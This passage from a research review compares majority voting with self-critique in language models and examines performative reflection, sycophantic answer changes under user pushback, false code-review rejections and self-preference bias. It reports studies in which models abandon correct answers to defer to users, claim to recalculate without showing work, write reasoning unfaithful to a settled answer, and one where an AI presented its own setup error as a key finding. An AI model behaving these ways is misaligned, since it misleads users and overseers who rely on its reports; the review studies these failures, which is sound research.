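| 7B, GSM8K | 92.7 | 90.7 | 8 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 24 |

Counting was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the 1.5B model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points with the 7B model, too little to distinguish from chance. The smallest model picked the first of the eight answers about three quarters of the time, so its choice was hardly better than a single attempt. On MATH-500, the 3B model's choices were right 52.0% of the time, while its individual attempts averaged 55.7%, so picking at random would have been more accurate.

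The gap narrowed at 7B because the model agreed with the majority more often, and there is little sign that the model got better at overruling the majority. When only one of the two was right, it was the model in about one case out of five on GSM8K and two out of six on MATH-500. These are far too few cases to predict what a larger model would do. Mirzaei expects judging to overtake voting only if more than half of a model's overrides become right, and notes that verifiers trained to judge answers have already beaten voting at about 7B.

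Overrides can be accurate without such training. In *RTLC* (2026), a model judged several times which of two responses was better, then criticised all of its verdicts before giving a final one. The final verdict differed from the majority on 24 items and was right on 18 of them.

The 7B result also depends on which questions are counted. Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. Best-of-N finished 2.4 points behind the equal-compute vote on the full set, but 2.7 points ahead on the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method gave a readable answer. The excluded questions tended to be harder, so neither figure is clearly right.

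### A review that never ran

The original form of Reflexion did surprisingly well on the smallest model, scoring 3.9 points above the equal-cost baseline on GSM8K and 1.7 above it on MATH-500, though neither lead was statistically significant. But Mirzaei found that it had never retried. The model had declared its first answer correct on all 300 questions, including the 26% of GSM8K answers and 54% of MATH-500 answers that were marked wrong. Its scores therefore reflect a single chain of thought followed by a short verdict, rather than any effect of reflection.

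With the 3B model, the same procedure accepted the first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions. The prompt's wording may matter too. Mirzaei asked for the verdict before a sentence of reasoning, an order that Liu and colleagues had linked to less stable verdicts.

On the 1.5B model, this procedure amounted to a single chain of thought, so the differences between its scores and those of the ordinary single chain of thought also give a rough idea of the noise. The procedure scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.0% and 47.3% for the ordinary chain of thought.

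Other systems have also skipped most of their reviews. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted its first draft on most questions when it could decide whether to revise. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a confidence check skipped the review on 163 of 164 programming problems, and accuracy stayed at 95.1%. Skipping was the right decision there, because without the check the review fixed 4 programs and broke 51, and accuracy fell to 66.5%. But the 95.1% score doesn't measure the quality of a review that ran on only one problem, so any test of optional review needs to report how often the review ran.

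### Does "Refining Over Resampling" show the opposite?

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, report that self-critique improves on a majority vote alone. Like Mirzaei, they used small open models on mathematics, with no additional training. Their method starts with eight independent attempts and puts each through four rounds. In each round, the model continues its reasoning, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight corrected answers then determines the final answer.

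Compared with a vote over eight unrefined attempts, refining the attempts raised average accuracy over five tests from 13.2% to 25.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 39.0% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. The other two models gained 7.4 and 4.5 points. But refinement takes 13 calls per attempt, or 104 in total, against eight for the vote, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct equal-budget comparison. They report accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but that figure is positive whenever accuracy rises, so it can't show whether a much larger vote would have done as well.

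They also tested the critic separately, by letting the model correct its reasoning without first criticising it. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 29.4% with the plain vote, 55.6% with correction alone and 58.0% with both correction and the critic. So 26.2 points of the 28.6-point gain came without any critique. Adding the critic raised scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points in nine of the ten pairings of model and test, and made no difference in the other. The largest of these gains was two problems on a 30-problem competition. Removing the critic also removes 32 calls, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of generating more text.

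The 29.4% starting score is oddly low. Mirzaei's Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 58.0% on 150 of the same questions with only an eight-way vote. Mirzaei used a version tuned to follow instructions, and Bilal and colleagues may not have. If they didn't, much of the improvement could come from getting an untuned model to finish its solutions and state an answer, although this wouldn't explain the stronger models' smaller gains.

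The one transcript that Bilal and colleagues print in full also gives some reason to doubt the critic. The problem is to find an angle, and the model has the correct answer, 28°, before the first critique. In the second round, the critic objects to a flawed step, but the equation it proposes would make the angle negative. The correction does not use that equation and arrives at 28° again.

The two papers don't really conflict. Mirzaei found that critique is a poor substitute for more attempts, and Bilal and colleagues found that a lot of refinement on top of eight attempts helps. Refinement might even be the better use of computation once more attempts stop improving a vote. In Mirzaei's tests of the 7B model on MATH-500, going from about eight attempts to 16 raised the vote's accuracy by less than a point. Bilal and colleagues found that 32 attempts at a competition problem contained only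 about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning. To settle the question, someone would have to compare Bilal and colleagues' method with a vote that uses the same total computation.

### Larger models

Mirzaei's study partly replicates a 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that voting often won at comparable budgets. It used 100 questions per test and reported no measure of statistical uncertainty.

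The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*. They tested five open models, each with at least 20 billion parameters, and compared independent attempts with successive revisions using the same number of calls. Revision was more accurate in 43 of 45 settings. The biggest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3 235B scored 76.7% with six successive calls and 30.0% with a vote among six independent attempts.

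A limit on length may explain much of this. Each call could use at most 4,096 tokens, which may not be enough for a competition problem. Six independent attempts could then all stop unfinished, while six successive calls could spend six times as many tokens on one solution. The prompt for the later calls began with an instruction to "continue your analysis". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, revision's lead was mostly between one and four points, though it was 11 to 15 with Qwen3 235B. When Sharma and Chopra made Qwen3 30B use its whole budget on GPQA-Diamond, revision still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. That result is harder to dismiss, although splitting a budget among separate attempts again leaves fewer tokens for each.

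Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied the reverse case, in which reading and writing share a fixed allowance of W tokens. If the question takes q tokens and fixed overhead takes c, a fresh attempt has W − q − c left for reasoning. A revision must also reread a draft of m tokens, which leaves W − q − c − m. In their tests on models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, self-refinement brought modest gains for the tokens it used and could lower accuracy when the allowance was tight. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. Room to reason could explain much of what both studies found, since successive calls gave Sharma and Chopra's models more of it, while rereading left Nguyen and colleagues' models with less.

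Qin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in any of these comparisons. They tried ordinary Self-Refine and a version with a deliberately sceptical critic, whose instructions required at least three drafts. They also had the model read eight independent attempts and write a final answer from them.

| Test | One attempt (%) | Eight-way vote | Self-Refine | Sceptical Self-Refine | Answer written from eight attempts |
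|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 77.2 |
| BabyVision (visual puzzles) | 19.6 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 48.0 | not reported | 53.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | not reported | 80.6 | 82.3 | 81.1 |

Sceptical review got four more questions right than the vote on GPQA-Diamond, out of 198, and eight fewer on BabyVision, out of 388. The two methods didn't use matched amounts of compute, so this is roughly a draw. On GPQA-Diamond, judging the eight attempts was much less accurate than voting among them, as with Mirzaei's small models, but it was also less accurate than a single attempt, so something else may have gone wrong.

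The same model judged better when it requested attempts one at a time and decided when to stop, scoring 85.9% on GPQA-Diamond with about two attempts per question. On one chemistry question, four attempts chose one molecule and three chose another. A majority vote would have picked the first molecule, but Claude correctly chose the second because two of the three attempts that chose it pointed out that the first lacked a symmetry the majority had assumed.

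*Learning to Refine* (2025) also suggests that model size matters. It compared a vote over candidate answers with a new answer that the model wrote after reading four candidates. Models with at least 14 billion parameters tended to gain more from rewriting than smaller ones did.

### When there is nothing to count

Voting only works when answers can match. Two correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number, but two good essays won't be identical, and two good plans may have different steps in a different order. Eight essays would get one vote each, so there would be no winner.

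Mirzaei points out that this makes mathematics an unusually hard test for self-critique, because the strongest alternative to it is available there. For an essay, the alternative to revising might be to pick one draft arbitrarily, and self-critique may well work better than that. The model could instead choose the best draft or combine several, but this requires the judgement that counting avoids.

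The programming results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 give some idea of how those options compare, since different programs can solve the same problem and a simple vote over their text wouldn't work. The model solved 82.3% of the problems with sceptical review and 81.1% when it wrote an answer from eight attempts, a difference of two problems out of 175. Both methods beat a single attempt by at least four percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about essays and plans, though, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

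## How much of a model's self-criticism is performative?

When a reasoning model rechecks an answer without being asked, it usually keeps it, even if it is wrong. When a user asks for criticism or expresses doubt, some models report faults in correct work or abandon right answers. The rates vary too much with the model, the task and the wording to give a single percentage.

### Rechecking inside the chain of thought

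Reasoning models often reach an answer, then write something like "wait, let me double-check" and continue. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this continued reasoning in 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A separate model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and everything after the first such line counted as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

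These figures alone don't show that the reflection is performative, because checking a right answer should confirm it. DeepSeek-R1's first answers were right 89% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would have confirmed 89% of them. Repeated checks also make correction look rarer than it is. If a model fixes a mistake and then confirms the new answer four times, only one of its five reflections counts as a correction, even though the review worked.

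It is more useful to know how many wrong first answers are still wrong at the end. The accuracies of the first and final answers give an estimate of how many the model repaired, minus any right answers it spoiled:

| Model | First answer, average (% right) | Final answer, average (% right) | Wrong answers repaired, all five tests | MATH-500 only | AIME 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14% | 67% | 3% |
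| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17% | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8% | 38% | 2% |

Across all eight models, the net repair was between 7% and 19%, so more than four fifths of the errors remained. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, at least 90% remained. The models did much better on MATH-500, which is easier, but some of that improvement may not be real. Human checkers disagreed with about 6% of the lines marked as answers, and only 5% to 16% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so a misread first answer could often be mistaken for a corrected error.

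The models also rechecked their answers most on easier problems, where rechecking was least necessary. DeepSeek-R1 stated an answer about six times per problem on MATH-500 and three times on the harder AIME 2025.

None of this covers corrections that a model makes before it first states an answer. If it fixes a mistake along the way, its first answer is already right.

Removing all reflection does some harm. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B at its first answer, it wrote 30% less but lost 3.8 points of accuracy. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) targeted only reflections that affirmed earlier steps. They found that the model had often given the first word of these reflections, such as "Wait", a fairly low probability. Blocking "Wait" in those cases shortened the output of five models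 by 8% to 19% with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of that rechecking therefore probably didn't improve the answer.

Reflection may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on several versions of a set of worked solutions, cut off after the first statement of the answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each version had the same total amount of text. Models trained on the versions with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the versions with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. They suggest that the longer solutions exposed the models to more ways of solving a problem.

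Varying the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction, from none to all, made no clear difference to the models' ability to correct themselves. After a wrong answer, their next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

### Has the model already settled on its answer?

A model might write out careful deliberation when its answer is already fixed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. The probes used the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) from part of a chain of thought. They compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. In the other, a second model read the text so far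 and reported whether the first had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the probes began near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the second model's accuracy changed over the course of the text, with zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a good deal of its text on the harder test may have been performative too.

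In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another, the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reached 90%. Then the model mentioned the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer.

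Backtracking and second thoughts seem to be at least partly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started above 90% and never dropped below it. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up about 2.0% of the steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. These rates don't support the abstract's stronger claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

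It is also unclear whether models voice reconsiderations at the moment their answers shift. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to voice a reconsideration soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS tended to voice reconsiderations before the shift. The results also changed with the size of the window Boppana and colleagues used. So backtracking is a sign that a response involved some real uncertainty, but not that the model changed its mind at that moment.

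They also use "performative" in a slightly different sense from the one here, to mean text that hides an answer the model has already settled on. That answer may well be right. A probe that predicts the model's choice doesn't show whether a check would have caught an error.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out corrections the model makes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that they often recovered without mentioning the error. In one case the planted error was 3 + 4 = 6, which led the chain of thought to conclude $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18.

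### Explaining an error and then repeating it

A model can also admit that something is wrong and still not fix it. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to write four questions at a time without copying from existing tests. After learning which questions had failed, they explained the failures, wrote themselves advice and tried again.

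The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models retried only the failed questions. The models also learned from outside feedback which questions had failed, so the result doesn't show whether they could have found the errors themselves.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time, but Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced a match about 75% of the time, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Asking a model to replace the failed questions without any reflection worked about as well as having it first write keywords or instructions for itself. Having it first explain the failure in writing did somewhat better, recovering roughly one more question. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others.

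In one transcript, o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It noted that it mustn't copy from existing tests, wrongly stated that the riddle wasn't in any of them, and submitted it. On the second attempt it submitted the riddle again with the same justification, so both times it mentioned the right rule without applying it.

Three models judged the questions, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

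### What happens when a user expresses doubt

Asking a model to criticize its answer is different from the model rechecking it unprompted, because the model can take the request, and maybe even a question like "Are you sure?", as a hint that the answer is wrong.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models change their answers when challenged, using a method called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered classification questions and then faced one of five challenges. They changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The models changed 27% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?"

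Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But 88% of its initial answers were right, so at those rates it would have lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy by changing right answers and gained at most 3.5 by correcting wrong ones.

A newer test shows that not all models have improved. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then mildly challenged or flatly contradicted their answers in separate conversations.

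| Model | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 fixed, 2 broken | 11 fixed, 14 broken |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 fixed, 72 broken | 11 fixed, 30 broken |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 fixed, 9 broken | 11 fixed, 93 broken |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 fixed, 6 broken | 18 fixed, 14 broken |

The number of wrong answers corrected ranged only from 6 to 18, while the number of right answers made wrong ranged from 2 to 93. Pressing harder led most models to correct a few more answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected only one more while abandoning 71% of its right answers.

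Oddly, the milder challenge did more harm to GPT-5.2, and a single set of 200 questions can't explain why. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) also found that GPT-5.2 dropped right answers when asked "Are you sure?", though only 20% of them in a sample of 20. It dropped none when the criticism addressed its reasoning without implying that the answer was wrong.

Small models can do even worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would raise accuracy only if a model started with less than about a quarter of its answers right.

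### Correcting an answer or giving in

A model may change its answer because it recalculated or because it deferred to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two by replaying conversations with and without the user's objection, since a model may also change its answer simply because someone asked again. In one task, six models had to track two counters through a series of calculations and say whether one of them ended above a certain value.

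Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to the objection by redoing the sum. Its replies contained visible calculations 15% of the time without an objection and 70% to 91% of the time after four of the six polite objections, and most of the recalculated answers were right. It was far more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in when a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion. It abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, and it switched sides in 98% of the replies that contained no visible work. One transcript is a clear example of performative critique. The model had correctly worked through 54 rounds of the calculation, but after the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new value that was wrong.

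Huang and Zhang also showed that a model can resist one kind of pressure and yield to another. On moral questions, a contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, while a mild challenge that gave no opinion raised it by 5. For Haiku, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. These questions had no agreed right answer, so the changes aren't necessarily errors, but they show why "Are you sure?" can't represent every request for criticism. Most of the models ran without a long chain of thought, and using one might have changed the results.

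The explanation that comes with a changed answer can be misleading. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose chain of thought stays correct under pressure while the answer they give the user becomes wrong. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models usually justified a switch by discussing the question, without mentioning the inserted text that had pushed them towards the wrong option. They also gave the new answer a high probability, so users couldn't have detected the error from the models' confidence.

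### False alarms about correct work

Code is a good place to look for invented faults, because tests can establish whether a program works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a task and a program, and asked whether the program did what the description required. Half of the programs were correct and half had a bug. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, some also asked for an explanation, and some asked for an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the models rejected these shares of the correct programs:

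| Model | Verdict only (%) | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

On all three sets of problems, every model rejected more correct programs when it was asked for a fix than when it was asked only for a verdict. Under the longest prompt, the model had to give its verdict first, so the extra rejections can't have come from reasoning written beforehand. Perhaps mentioning problems and fixes was enough to suggest that something was wrong with the program.

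The verdicts still largely depended on whether the code was correct. With the longest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected over 99% of the buggy HumanEval programs and 36% of the correct ones. But the reviewer's usefulness depends on how much of the code is correct. If nine in ten programs were correct, about three quarters of its rejections at those rates would be false alarms.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by reason. In almost half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. In 13%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most", and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. DeepSeek also ran into invented issues when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade mathematical proofs.

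These rates may overstate the problem for self-critique. Some descriptions were ambiguous, so a few rejections may have been reasonable. The programs were also reference solutions, not the models' own work. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models tended to underrate the correctness of code written by people, but not of code written by models.

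False alarms can also be very rare. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would point out a false premise in a user's request for recommendations. It used 400 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they contained the false premise. The models wrongly criticised 0.55% of the valid requests and missed about half of the flawed ones, so nearly all of their errors on this task were failures to object.

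How often self-critique turns the same model's right answers into wrong ones can depend on the task. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost none of its right answers on the satisfiability puzzles but 38% of its right answers on the multiple-choice reasoning questions.

### Three tests for performative critique

Researchers can test whether a model's self-criticism is performative by having it review answers known to be right or wrong. The model answers questions that have reliable answers, then critiques each answer in a new conversation, always with the same prompt. If it rejects right and wrong answers at about the same rate, the critique is performative. The model's own answers are the best ones to use, because models can miss errors in their own output that they would catch elsewhere (the self-correction blind spot). If the model makes too few errors, researchers can add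 some by changing one step in a correct answer, as in *RPCBench*'s matched pairs.

A few dozen right answers and a few dozen wrong ones are enough to detect a large difference in how often the model rejects each, but not a small one. If it rejects 13 of 20 wrong answers and 10 of 20 right ones, for example, the difference could easily be due to chance.

To test whether a critique's content matters, researchers can take the critique a model wrote for one answer, attach it to a different answer to the same question, and ask for a revision. If the revisions improve as much as they do with the real critique, its content isn't what helps. Having the model try again without a critique shows how much of the improvement comes from the extra attempt, which Weatherhead and colleagues found can be most of it.

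Models may also respond differently to a critique when they are told they wrote it. *Who Flips?* (2026) shows models an argument for a wrong option, sometimes with a note saying that the model itself wrote it in an earlier session. The wording is otherwise identical, so any difference in how often the model changes its answer is due to the note. The same comparison would work with a critique in place of the argument.

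An evaluator can check each fault a model alleges by asking it to quote the requirement that the answer violates and give a specific case in which the answer fails. The evaluator can then run the case, redo the calculation or look up the source. It is important to count the confirmed faults, and not only the correct verdicts, because a model can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. When the models in Jin and Chen's study correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, their explanation named the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time.

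When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, running the fix can also help check whether the rejection was right. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's fix, and overruled the rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix either behaved the same way or failed. This cut false rejections on HumanEval from an average of 55% to 16%, though in most cases the models also accepted slightly more programs with bugs. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which are close to an answer key, and weaker tests would let more bugs through.

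## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

Models miss their own mistakes for at least four reasons. A model may lack the knowledge it needs to see that an answer is wrong. It may repeat the error when it reviews the answer. The draft may mislead it. Or it may be able to correct the mistake but fail to, because its training contained few examples of self-correction. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same mistake.

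*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best models tested, ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lack of knowledge seems an unlikely reason for missing this mistake, since GPT-6 Astra had set the token limit itself, but the case doesn't show which of the other causes was responsible.

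### Missing knowledge and the generation-verification gap

Reviewing several answers and keeping the best ones helps only if the reviewer tends to favour right answers over wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*. A model f answers question x with answer y with probability f(y | x), and J(f) is its average accuracy. A verifier g gives each answer a score u(x, y), and a rule w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. The reweighted model, f[w(u)], gives each answer a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(u(x, y)). The gap is the change in accuracy:

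gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u)]) − J(f).

When a model reviews its own answers, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right four times. It then reviews all ten answers and accepts three of the four right ones and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. If it had accepted two right answers and three wrong ones, half of each kind, accuracy would still be 40% and the gap would be zero, even if the reviews looked thorough.

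The gap measures how well a model chooses among its answers, so a model with a positive gap could still revise them badly.

On factual questions, models can gain almost nothing from checking their own answers. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen2 models on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The largest model answered 41% correctly, but filtering answers by the models' own verdicts never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. A model can check a sum by redoing it or working backwards from the result, but to check who wrote a song, it has to rely on the same memory that produced the answer.

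A model may also be unable to check an answer, even when checking is easy in principle. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. Qwen2 72B's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% when it filtered its own solutions, but the three smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. Many mid-sized models could filter their answers to grade-school maths problems, and Song and colleagues suggest the difference is that their training data included checks of maths but not of sudoku.

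### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Newer work shows that a model can sometimes check a fact that it can't reliably produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them repeatedly during training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. This gap usually closed with more training, but it reopened when the models later trained on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition.

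The gap between recognising a fact and recalling it depends on how much the model has been exposed to that fact. With too little exposure it can do neither, and with enough it can do both. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they compared widely reported facts, such as stock-market closing prices, with more obscure ones, such as winning lottery numbers.

For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was in between. It recalled about 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown, and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, these rates imply that the model would accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time.

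This may not contradict the result on Natural Questions. If most of those questions concerned facts that the models either knew well or had barely seen, any gap would have been small. The wrong answers also came from different sources, since Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, while Song and colleagues had the models judge their own answers. A model probably finds it harder to reject its own wrong guess, because whatever made the guess seem likely is still present during the review.

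Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully improve GPT 5.4's or Gemini 3's recall or their overall accuracy at checking, which is what missing knowledge would predict.

Models can also fail to reject outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one too. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with music charts. They were less likely to reject the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later. A model acting as a reviewer could therefore approve an outdated answer that it wouldn't give itself.

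### Errors that the author and reviewer share

A second look catches more mistakes if the reviewer's errors are independent of the author's, which they probably aren't when the same model does both jobs. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered over 90% of the stock-market questions correctly, but Davidson and colleagues found that they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. Some of this overlap may just be because some questions are harder than others. Two copies of one model would presumably share more mistakes.

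Agreement between a model's attempts is therefore an imperfect sign that they are right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter maths model answer each training problem 32 times, and trained it by rewarding the answers that matched the majority. At first, its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as when they trained it with the correct answers.

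On the largest set of training problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as agreement among the model's attempts jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Ordinary review doesn't reward agreement as this training did, so it wouldn't fail so dramatically, but the result shows that a model's attempts can agree almost completely and still be wrong.

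### Do models favour their own work?

Some models favour their own answers, but much of what looks like favouritism is a failure to tell which answer is better. A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a model gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added another control for cases where a judge had to choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and another model's better one. They replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original choice didn't show a preference for its own work.

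On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answer to a right one about 34% of the time, but its results imply that it preferred other models' wrong answers about 41% of the time. Gemma 2 9B, however, seemed biased toward its own answers. On open-ended requests, it chose its own inferior answer about 44% of the time and other models' about 21% of the time. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this comparison as a control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

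The remaining bias can run in either direction. In *UDA* (2025), which compared how models rated answers on one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers differed from other judges' ratings by −38% to +90%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family and from models that behave similarly, so a closely related model may not be a very independent reviewer.

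Recent models still fall short on realistic tasks, so a model reviewing its own work would have plenty to reject. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model preferred its own output to better human work on such tasks, the cause could be bias or an inability to recognise better work. Telling which would require a control like Roytburg and colleagues'.

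### The draft as misleading context

A language model generates each word based on the text before it, so a wrong draft can influence the review. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that once a model had stated something false, the text it wrote next tended to be consistent with the false statement. This is a reason to separate drafting from reviewing, as Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia does.

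It is hard to tell this explanation apart from the others by watching a model review its own draft. For example, Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely change their first answer, which could be because the draft misleads them or because they lack the knowledge to correct it. A better test is to keep the wrong text the same and change only who appears to have written it.

### Self-Correction Bench

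Tsui (2025) ran this kind of test in *Self-Correction Bench*, placing a wrong answer to each question either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. The model pointed out the mistake and gave the correct answer when the 3 was in the user's message, but when the 3 was in its own response, it ended the response without correcting it.

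Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made. The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (share corrected in the model's own response) / (share corrected in the user's message).

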